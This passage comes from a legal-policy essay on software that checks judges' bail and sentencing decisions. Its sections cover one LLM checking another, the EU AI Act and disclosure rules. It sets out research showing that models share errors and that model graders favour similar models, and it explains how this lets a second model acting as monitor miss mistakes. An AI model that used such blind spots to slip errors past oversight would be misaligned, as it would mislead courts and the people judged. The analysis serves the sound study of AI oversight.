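*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) simulated a related process in which one decision affects the next risk score. Risk could build up over a series of decisions in ways that a single test of the tool would miss. Designers could limit this in sentencing by training the model on provisional sentences and leaving out changes that followed an alert. They would still need to watch for judges who learn to anticipate the checker.

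One-way alerts can arise even when nobody wants harsher courts. McKay explains that a judge's mistake is visible only when the judge releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime, not when the judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A court that designs alerts around known mistakes will therefore tend to target lenient decisions. Insight was one-sided in a different way. SSA required hearing offices to use it on fully favorable decisions, with good reason, since claimants don't appeal those.

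Even a score that isn't designed to push decisions in one direction may do so. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) examines the danger that such scores lead people to give more weight to reducing risk and less to other aims. According to a summary of their experiments in NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants who saw the scores became more averse to risk. A judge might predict a defendant's behavior more accurately with the score and still jail more people, because the score draws attention to danger and leaves out the defendant's job and children.

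A second opinion that deliberately favors one side can be fair if it protects the person who has most to lose. Kentucky's law recommended leniency for low and moderate risk defendants and made no recommendation for high risk ones. The proposal to question only refusals of refugee claims is similar. A sentencing checker could flag only terms above 30 months, and by the same arithmetic as before, the average sentence would fall from 24 months to about 22.9. Victims might object that a sentence can also be unjustly short. A legislature could reply that it is worse for the state to take too much of somebody's freedom than too little, and that prosecutors in many legal systems can appeal short sentences.

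The benchmark would drift downward under this design if the model learned from decisions it had influenced, so a protective tilt needs the same precautions as a harsh one. It also needs to be adopted openly. Kentucky's legislature passed its recommendation as a law, which voters could read and oppose, but an agency can reverse a tilt much more quietly. Albright cites research on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

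### Pressure to rule like everyone else

A checker based on past rulings can also keep the law from changing. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that turning rules and procedures into software makes them harder to change. In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, judges adapt the law gradually, as an unusual ruling persuades later judges and eventually becomes normal. The law also changes as judges absorb new ideas and younger judges replace those who retire, whereas software changes only if somebody pays to update it.

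Suppose some judges begin to give burglars who care for young children 12 months instead of 24. These sentences fall two spreads below the prediction, so any shorter sentence triggers an alert. If 20 of the last 1,000 sentences reflect the new approach, retraining on those 1,000 lowers the average by only about a quarter of a month. The alerts will continue until many more judges have ignored them, and judges who give in to them will make the new approach look rarer than it is. In the Chinese courts with deviation alerts, judges who take the new approach might also have to persuade a court leader.

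Crootof doubts that the judge's power to override the software will keep outcomes fair as social values change. Overrides are meant for exceptional cases, but a change in values may make the software's result unfair in ordinary cases too. Judges may lose the habit of questioning the result, or accept it to avoid the criticism that comes with rejecting it. If the job consisted mostly of approving standard results, it might also attract a different kind of person.

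Rule checks can also lock in a programmer's choices. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. For the same driving record, programs that followed the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, and programs that followed its intent issued 1.5. Judges and police officers choose between letter and intent all the time, but they can choose differently when circumstances change.

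The chief executive of Learned Hand, which makes a drafting tool for judges, hopes that people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. John Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge whose old court uses the tool, objects to uniformity as a goal. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026) thinks a lack of independent thinking is a bigger problem than a lack of conformity. When trial judges face a new question, their different answers give higher courts more to consider. A shared program could remove that variety, and one misreading of a case could spread through an entire court. The two states also have different laws, so some differences between their rulings are correct.

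Variety is less valuable to the people who appear before these judges. A man who goes to prison for 39 months gains nothing from knowing that another judge's 24-month sentence will help an appeal court develop the law. Many decisions about bail and sentence produce no detailed opinion for other judges to learn from. Crootof accepts that locking in a rule can be useful when a society wants to protect it from erosion, as constitutions do. A rule against exceeding the maximum sentence is a good candidate. For sentences within the legal range, a court could collect judges' reasons for departing from the benchmark. If the same reason kept appearing, such as the care of young children, the court could review the benchmark.

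### Judges without a checker

The comparison also has to include existing unfairness. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* studied defendants in Miami and Philadelphia who were close to the line between release and jail. Among those only just released, white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be arrested again before their cases ended. The two groups should have been about equally risky if judges applied the same standard to everyone, so judges had apparently accepted more risk from white defendants. The bias was greater among defendants who looked high-risk on paper.

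A checker trained on the decisions of judges who apply a double standard would copy it, while one that compared defendants' likely behavior might expose it. In the New York bail simulation, the model reduced racial disparities, crime and the number of people jailed, but that result depends on the model making the decisions. If judges used it only for second opinions, they could accept its advice more readily for some groups than for others, as happened in Kentucky.

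Jens Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove, according to Communications of the ACM. A judge may not know why one burglar seemed more dangerous than another, but researchers can rerun a model with one fact changed and compare the results. If a checker also recorded judges' provisional decisions, researchers could tell whether a disparity arose before or after the judges saw its alerts. Suppose provisional sentences average 24 months for two groups with similar cases, but final sentences average 23 months for one and 25 for the other. Either the alerts or the judges' responses to them must have caused the gap. If the provisional sentences already differed by two months, the problem began before the checker was involved.

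This works only if someone outside the judge's chambers can study the records. Hannah Sassaman of the Media Mobilizing Project, an advocacy group, told The Intercept that courts turned down her requests for information when she tried to build a national database of risk tools. In some places, courts did not give a defendant's score to the defense lawyer. A court could publish pooled figures for alerts and changed sentences by group without naming any judge. This would protect judges' private first impressions and still let defendants see whether the checker was treating people like them differently.

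## Should one model check another in a legal decision?

A court could also have one model check another. In the burglary case, one LLM might read the file and recommend 39 months, and a second might check that recommendation against the same file. Alternatively, the first model might flag the judge's own 39-month sentence, and the second would review the alert before the judge saw it. The judge might see both outputs every time, or only when the models disagree.

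Courts with too few staff have the most to gain from automated checks. Staff at the main trial court in Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 debt-collection cases a year in which a creditor asks to win by default. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, although a file averages 55 pages and they have more than a dozen legal requirements to check. In an audit of 188 cases that creditors had won, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim brought too late, and another 10% should have ended in a smaller award.

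A model can process all 55 pages of every file and compare each citation with a database. Adding a second model costs little more, and when the two disagree, the staff know which files deserve more than four minutes. But this check works only if the models make mistakes in different cases.

### Why independence matters

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim came too late, and each is wrong in a share p of cases. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if one model's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if the models always fail together. Then:

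probability that both are wrong = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each model is wrong in 10% of cases, both are wrong in 1% of cases when r is 0 and in 5.5% when r is 0.5.

On a yes-or-no question, two models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so they are wrong in 1.2% of the cases where they agree (1 ÷ 82). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right in 85.5% of cases and both are wrong in 5.5%, so they are wrong in 6% of the cases where they agree (5.5 ÷ 91).

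The table applies this to 10,000 cases in which one model drafts and the other checks. The middle row uses the average correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured among nine LLMs.

| Correlation | Disagreements | Drafter's 1,000 mistakes that the checker exposes | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 900 | 1.2% |
| 0.39 | 1,098 | 549 | 5.1% |
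| 0.5 | 900 | 450 | 6.0% |

A higher correlation makes the system look better, because the models disagree less and the judge has fewer cases to review. But at a correlation of 0.5, the checker misses more than half of the drafter's mistakes.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Shared mistakes like these would not show up as a disagreement that could alert a judge to a problem.

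Among the 71 models, those from the same company made matching errors about two percentage points more often than those from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' errors about 5.5 points more often. More accurate models therefore tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

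Accurate models also agree often simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases. If they match in 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For yes-or-no questions and equal error rates, this simple version gives the same number as r. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Harder questions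 explained little of the trend.

Kohli's nine models came from seven developers. Their average correlation of 0.391 implies that they were worth about two independent models:

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

On the main set of 1,000 questions, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets, the best single model beat the vote. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. The task was to decide how one sentence relates to another, and an answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. The main set deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

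The pattern was similar for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right by itself.

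That vote included weak models, one of which was right only 57.7% of the time, so we can infer little from it about what two strong models could do together. The four strongest models gave the most similar answers. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same developer as Opus. Strong models give similar answers partly because they are often right.

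*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests more directly whether a panel catches another model's confident errors, using automated grading tasks. It compared 83 confident errors by one model with the middle verdict of three LLMs from different developers, which repeated the error in 82 cases. Some of the 83 may be faults in the answer key. If the rest are real errors, a court that relied on this panel would have received almost no warning of them.

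### Models that favor similar models

A model that checks its own draft may also be too lenient. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LLMs scored their own text too generously. To test whether using a different model as the grader solves this, they had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the grader's, the higher its grades, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65.

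For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with the small Qwen model's 41%.

In Kim and colleagues' explanation, a grader marks a mistake as correct when it has learned the same wrong rule as the drafter, even if it does not recognize the drafter as a related model. The grader also marks down better models on questions that it would get wrong itself. A court that used a cheap, weak model to check a strong one could therefore get false alarms in the cases where the strong model was most useful.

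Reliance on a single vendor extends the problem beyond one courtroom. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes a Westlaw tool that runs on OpenAI's models and promises lawyers "the same analysis of briefs from both parties that judges can see". If both lawyers and the judge's clerk rely on the tool and it misses a precedent, perhaps nobody in the case will find that precedent. An appeal court using the same tool might miss it too.

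Kim and colleagues simulated something similar in hiring. Twenty firms each picked an LLM at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the harm. But it shows that having 20 employers, or several courts, may give people fewer separate chances than it seems to.

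### Making the second model more independent

Choosing a second model from a different developer is easy and probably helps a little, but giving it different information is likely to help more. Two of the hardest Colombian questions depended on an official resolution that the researchers had not given to the models, and another concerned a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Supplying those documents might have helped with these questions, but adding a sixteenth model would not have.

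In the burglary case, the drafter might work from a summary that leaves out the threat to the woman in her kitchen. If the checker receives the same summary, both models may recommend 24 months. The checker should start from the witness statements and reach its own answer before it receives the drafter's.

*GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, cites what may be the best evidence in favor of panels. In that research, three pooled models graded exam scripts with the full grading context. They agreed with expert marks more closely than the best single model did, by up to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The graders in *GPBam* itself receive a reference solution along with the case and the essay. A court has no reference solution for an undecided case, but it has the text of the statute and a database of real precedents.

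Narrow checks can use material such as a citation database or the case file without a second LLM. A citation database does not share the drafting LLM's tendencies, so its errors should be almost uncorrelated with the LLM's. Worledge and colleagues applied this idea in the Default Assistant, a tool they designed with the Los Angeles court. An LLM first extracts quotations and tables that bear on a legal requirement. Ordinary software then searches the file for each one and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the LLM writes a recommendation with links to the remaining passages.

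This step blocks invented quotations but not misread ones. Only about half of the laws that models cited in the Colombian study were correct. A database would reveal which of the others did not exist, but it would not catch real laws that did not fit the question. Many legal AI systems that use several models do not block even invented quotations. *LabourCrew* (2026) reviews earlier systems that assign models the roles of judge, prosecutor and lawyer, and reports that these roles improved legal decisions in simulations. But the systems only instructed the models to cite sources properly and did not restrict which citations they could use.

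A court could also instruct the second model to argue against every draft. This might bring out a neglected fact, but the model would object to sound drafts as well as bad ones, so the judge would still not know which drafts needed attention. The experiments on skilled argument suggest that some of the objections would also be persuasive but wrong.

The parties can check an AI draft themselves. Ehrlich describes a California appeal court that sends its tentative opinion to both sides before the hearing, and suggests that a court could do the same with an AI draft and ask the lawyers what it got wrong. They know things that are missing from the file, and the losing side has a strong incentive to find mistakes. In Los Angeles debt cases, though, only 6% of defendants respond.

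### Debate between models

In a debate, models exchange answers and reasons before they settle on a result. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 264 yes-or-no questions about whether legal provisions support a statement. One was whether a guardian can cancel a purchase of daily necessities by an adult under guardianship. Under the Japanese provision supplied, the answer is no. Three copies of the same model, each with a different expert persona, debated the answer, then either voted or continued until enough of them agreed.

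| Percentage of correct answers | One model alone | Debate, then vote | Debate to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 68.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.6 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2 | 85.2 | 88.6 |

Debate improved the two middling models by up to eight percentage points, but it made the weakest model worse and did not help the strongest. In tests with Qwen3 8B, adding participants helped slightly, but adding rounds reduced accuracy because the copies of the model reinforced each other's mistakes.

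All four models are far weaker than the best ones now available, so a court that used a leading model might gain little. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) is consistent with this. Adding another LLM to judge the debate helped on general knowledge questions, but the benefit shrank on legal tasks and with stronger models. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, debate was less accurate than the best single model, even when it mixed different models. The best debate reached 87.0% accuracy, while the best single model reached 89.6%.

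Debate can also hide the models' initial disagreement. If one model first proposes 39 months and the other 24, and they settle on 30, a judge who sees only the 30 will not know that they disagreed. The system should record each model's first answer and show it to the judge, for the same reason that a judge should record a provisional decision.

### Tests in Los Angeles and in arbitration

Worledge and colleagues tested the Default Assistant on 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 real debt cases with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students without it. Accuracy rose most, from 78% to 88%, on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time.

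On most requirements, students using the assistant did better than unaided students or the assistant alone. When checking the debtor's address, for example, unaided students were right 85% of the time, the assistant 89%, and the two together 92%. The students and the model therefore seem to have made partly different mistakes, whereas two LLMs often make the same ones. Students caught most of the assistant's errors, but they still accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students got right.

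The students were new to this work, and they had a checklist and more time than court staff have. Serious defects were also rare. Only six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a gap in the chain of companies that had owned the debt, and each group missed half of them. The trial supports using a narrow assistant that lets people check its evidence, but it did not test what a second LLM would add.

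Arbitration has moved closer to machine decisions. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents, without a hearing. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* explains that the AAA trained it on past construction awards and on examples labeled by experts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a system of several AI agents that summarizes the submissions, takes corrections from the parties and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning and can revise the result before signing it.

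The parties' corrections are a better check than a second LLM's summary. A builder whose claim is about a late delivery will notice if the summary describes it as a complaint about quality. The arbitrator's final review is less independent, because the arbitrator starts from a complete draft and is fully exposed to anchoring.

The American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that in early tests the system delivered decisions about 20% faster and cut costs by around 35%. These figures do not show how often arbitrators changed the drafts, or how many of the changes were right. Real cases could not yet provide this information in the spring of 2026, because the system had not issued its first award by March, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

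### When both models agree

A judge who sees that two models agree may check the draft less carefully. Agreement justifies some extra confidence, but if the models share weaknesses, it justifies less than it seems to.

An invented example shows how less careful reading could cancel the benefit of a second model. Suppose a judge without one reads every draft carefully and catches 60% of the drafter's 1,000 mistakes, leaving 400. With a second model, the judge studies the disagreements and catches 90% of the mistakes there, but skims everything else and catches only 20%. If the models are independent, 170 mistakes remain. If their correlation is 0.5, 485 remain, which is more than without the second model. The two approaches break even at a correlation of about 0.37, slightly below the average that Kohli found. These figures don't count sound drafts that the judge makes worse after a wrong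 objection.

The experiments on deference described earlier mostly gave people advice from one machine, so they cannot show how much judges would relax their scrutiny when a second model checks the first. A court could reduce the risk by sending the judge some cases on which the models agree along with those on which they disagree, without saying which are which. The judge would then have to read each file on its merits, which would take up some of the time the second model was supposed to save.

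More checks can also make it harder to say who was responsible for a mistake. The drafter's operator can blame the checker, the clerk can blame both, and the judge may assume the clerk read the file. Something like this can happen without AI. Ehrlich has heard judges in the California appeal court discuss "what the tentative says" as though none of them had helped to write it, probably because a staff attorney had.

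A Canadian court has set aside an arbitration award because of excessive reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when a decision has no obvious flaws such as invented cases. A record of each model's output and of the documents the judge opened would help. It would also help if the court named one person to perform each check, regardless of who is ultimately responsible under the law.

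### Who checks the checker?

A second model that approves a decision could also be wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output in high-risk fields, makes this objection and notes that cross-checking between models reduces errors without eliminating them. A third model could be wrong too, and it might share the errors of the first two.

LLMs have also proved unreliable graders of some legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1 scored highest on the written judgment, with 37 points out of 100, and none of the models passed. The examiners noted that the best of these judgments looked authentic at first glance. When another LLM graded the judgments, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

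*LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found a mixed result with a newer model. The study simulated Chinese civil lawsuits in which LLMs played clients, lawyers and judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 217 people with legal backgrounds then rated how realistic the results were on a ten-point scale. Claude gave the simulated judges an average of 9.5, while the people gave them 8.9. Claude gave the clients an average of 7.7, while the people gave them 9.0. Claude's scores were within one point of the people's on 64% of the measures compared. A court could not safely assume that a model that grades lawyers well also grades judges well.

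The chain of checkers can stop wherever a person or ordinary software can easily confirm the answer. Anyone can open a cited case, or check with a calculator that 20 months plus eight minus four is 24. Otherwise, the court can use the blind review described earlier on a random sample of cases in which the models agreed. In a sample of 200, the earlier figures imply two or three errors if the models are independent and about 12 if their correlation is 0.5. Even a fairly small court could therefore learn whether its second model was worth having, provided the questions had clear answers.

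### Tasks that suit a second model

Checking citations and arithmetic is the easiest use to justify, and ordinary software can do much of it. A second LLM is more useful for finding missed issues, because the wording varies too much for simple rules. It could list every argument in the defense lawyer's brief and report that the draft doesn't address the one about the burglar's guilty plea. If that were a false alarm, the judge would spend a minute checking the brief.

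The case for using a second model is much weaker when the question is whether a witness is credible. If the woman in the kitchen and the burglar give different accounts of the threat, two models with the same transcript have the same gaps in their evidence, and neither can observe how the witnesses answered questions in court. If both models concluded that she was lying, the second would add little to the first. A second model could still find a contradiction between her testimony and her police statement, which the judge could weigh after hearing her explanation.

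In disputes about values, agreement between two models cannot show that a judge was wrong to soften a harsh rule. Ehrlich believes that judges sometimes need to recognize when a legally correct result is unacceptable and look for a lawful way around it, and that AI cannot do this. When Posner and Saran repeated their war crimes experiment with many other LLMs, most applied precedent much as GPT-4o had. Two such models would often agree that the judge had made a mistake, but they may agree only in applying the rule that the judge has reason to question.

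## What do the law and court rules require?

Legislators and courts have mostly written rules for software that drafts rulings or predicts behavior, with little thought for second opinions. A court that wants software to check its judges' decisions has to work out how those rules apply. The answer often depends on whether the burglary judge's software corrects a citation, reports that a 39-month sentence is unusual, or argues for 24 months.

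### May a court use a checker at all?

The European Union has the most detailed law. Its AI Act of 2024 allows courts to use AI but sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by purpose. The list includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The developer, or "provider", of such a system must manage its risks, document its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. A court that uses the system is a "deployer" and also has duties.

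An LLM that decides the burglary case afresh clearly belongs on the list. The Act's preamble excludes software for purely ancillary administrative tasks that do not affect individual cases, such as anonymizing judgments. A system stays on the list even if a judge remains in charge. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification, because it cannot change the system's purpose. The Commission acknowledges that these guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

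Some checkers may still avoid the high-risk duties through Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that do limited tasks and pose no significant risk to people's rights. One such task is improving the result of finished human work, for example by polishing a document's language. Another is detecting deviations from earlier decisions, as long as the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The preamble's example is software that checks afterward whether a teacher has departed from a usual grading pattern. A deviation alert does the same kind of check on a judge's decisions.

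A developer could argue that the burglary alert qualifies for the exemption because the judge reviews it before changing anything. The burglar's lawyer could reply that 39 months was only a provisional decision, so there was no completed assessment, and that the alert's purpose is to influence the sentence. The lawyer has the better argument for alerts that arrive before the ruling is final, because the exemption is also meant for systems that do not materially influence outcomes, and a court would want a checker only if it sometimes changed a judge's mind. The developer's argument is stronger for an audit of old sentences.

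Laux and Ruschemeier point out that developers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption, and no authority has to approve the decision beforehand. The Act's provision on automation bias covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to exempt ones. A judge may defer to a deviation alert whether or not its developer meant it to influence the decision. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a checker that predicts whether a defendant will miss court remains high-risk.

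None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for systems listed in Annex III.

### Can a developer be responsible for a judge's psychology?

Under Article 14 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, which suggests to them that legislators worried less about people wrongly rejecting a machine's advice than about people wrongly following it. A cautious developer might therefore design a checker whose advice judges reject too often. That would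 harm courts where judges already override good advice too often, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did.

The developer controls only some of the causes of automation bias, such as the wording of alerts and the instructions that come with them, while the court controls the judge's workload and training. Article 26 requires the court to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together to require the court to deal with the causes it controls. This seems the fairer reading, because the developer cannot reduce a judge's workload.

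Laux and Ruschemeier do not think a developer could comply with Article 14 just by putting a warning on the login screen, because the article requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that makes nobody more aware does not achieve that. They think a provider whose measures fail could face a substantial fine.

The failure would be difficult to prove, because one ruling rarely shows that a judge was biased toward the machine, and re-creating the judge's working conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the system's records for signs of inattention. If a judge accepted most alerts within five seconds, for example, an expert could reasonably doubt that the judge had reread the file. But the expert could not show that the resulting sentences were wrong, because the only accepted test of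 a judicial decision is another legal procedure, such as an appeal.

Making judges aware of automation bias may not prevent it. Explaining omission errors to the students in Skitka's flight simulator did not reduce those errors, so a developer could make every judge aware of the bias and they could still miss whatever the checker fails to flag. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will support the Act to refer to current research. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for bias might be best, but doubt that legislators would require this for every high-risk system. The cost of testing would be easier to justify for a checker intended for all of a country's courts.

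### Is it enough that a human decides?

Nearly all the rules for courts require a human to make the decision. Draft guidelines on generative AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, guarantee access to a human judge and provide that AI output is never binding. The Quebec Superior Court enforced a similar principle in 2026 when it set aside a labor arbitrator's decision. According to *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026), it did so because the arbitrator had written the reasons with the help of AI. The Tribune reported that the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent precedents, and that Judge Martin Sheehan held that an arbitrator cannot delegate the power to decide to anyone, much less to an LLM.

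A second opinion is easier to defend against this objection because the judge has already reasoned through the case. But if the burglary judge moves from 39 months to 24 only because the checker predicted 24, the judge has in effect delegated the final sentence.

Under EU data protection law, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how people use the system as well as who signs the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a separate directive has a similar rule for criminal justice. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organization could comply with the AI Act's rules on oversight and still make automated decisions under the GDPR.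 A court seems unlikely to do this if its judges often reject the checker's advice. The risk is greater if judges enter a rough number and then adopt whatever the checker suggests.

Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people to oversee algorithms, which people generally do badly. He also argues that the policies make flawed tools look legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final word, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to show, before using a tool, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit this evidence for public review.

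One reply is that imperfect oversight still prevents some harm. The Dane County judges, for example, avoided some needless cash bail by often rejecting the score's recommendations. In an earlier article on human oversight, Johann Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, as democracies do with officials. Green could agree with much of this, but he objects to governments using oversight in place of evidence that a tool works. The Dane County judges were useful partly because the score was poor.

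Second opinions change the argument somewhat, because the judge would decide the case even without the checker. The checker is then more likely to give the judge's decision false legitimacy than to gain it from the judge. An appeal court may look less closely at a 39-month sentence that passed an automated check, even if the check covered only the legal maximum. Green's demand for evidence in advance still makes sense. Canada's Federal Court has accepted part of it. *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, in Canadian Lawyer, reports the court's statement that it would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public. That promise might not cover a checker, because a checker does not make the ruling.

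### Must the parties be told, and may they answer?

The leading American case on secret algorithms is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

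Loomis lost, partly because he could see the scores and check the information behind them. The court emphasized that he and the judge had the same report, and the judge said the sentence would have been the same without it. The court also held that in future cases a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence.

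An alert that only the judge sees lacks the shared access that helped the state win. Suppose the judge settles on 39 months, then raises the term to 45 after such an alert. The alert may have counted an earlier conviction of another man with the same name, a mistake the burglar would have spotted at once. His position would be closer to that of the defendant in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on a confidential report.

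European human rights law leads to a similar result. In *Vermeulen v. Belgium* (1996), a state law officer advised Belgium's highest court to reject an appeal, and the appellant had no chance to reply. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, even though the officer was independent. Parties must normally be able to comment on any submission meant to influence the court. That arguably includes an automated checker's argument for a shorter prison sentence, but not its correction of a page number.

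Judges take some advice privately, from clerks and from each other. The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, on which many states base their rules, permits this if the judge avoids learning facts outside the record and still decides personally. A judge who wants written advice from an outside legal expert must notify the parties and give them a chance to respond. A checker that finds a contradiction between two pages of the draft resembles a clerk. A deviation alert uses a database of other cases that neither side has examined, so it is more like the outside expert.

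This suggests a workable rule that judges may keep a check private if it uses only the draft, the case file and published law, but should disclose a check that uses anything else. The rule is harder to apply to an LLM that recommends an outcome, since nobody can list what it learned in training, so disclosing its use is safer. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, guidelines that all of Quebec's courts adopted together in August 2026, similarly advise judges against using generative AI to obtain outside information or analysis that could affect a decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it.

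Disclosure rules vary. From December 2027, EU courts will have to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, unless the developer has concluded that the system is exempt. The guidance for judges in England and Wales does not generally require them to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

If the parties learn of alerts only after the ruling, the losing side may try to appeal on the ground that the judge ignored one. Suppose the checker warned that a draft sentencing decision gave no credit for the guilty plea, and the judge signed it anyway. If the judge did forget the credit, the defendant can appeal on that ground without mentioning the alert, and if the judge gave the credit in words that the checker misread, the alert is not evidence of an error.

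Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026) reported that Norway's Gulating Court of Appeal had quashed a decision that omitted the claimant's argument but recited several others that nobody had made. People suspected that the lower court had used AI, but the appeal court didn't need to settle that question to see from the ruling itself that the judge had failed to address the claimant's case.

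An ignored alert might matter more when an appeal concerns the judge's discretion, because the judge had a chance to explain an unusual sentence and did not. But if appeal courts often treated ignored alerts as errors, judges would learn to accept alerts to protect themselves. Showing the alert to both sides before the ruling would largely avoid this problem. The lawyers could argue about whether the threat in the kitchen justified the longer term, and an appeal court could then review the judge's answer.

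### Who may see a judge's alerts?

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log their operation automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. The authorities that enforce the Act may not interfere with judges' judicial work. But the Act does not settle whether a court president may read the burglary judge's alerts, a question that may matter more to the judge.

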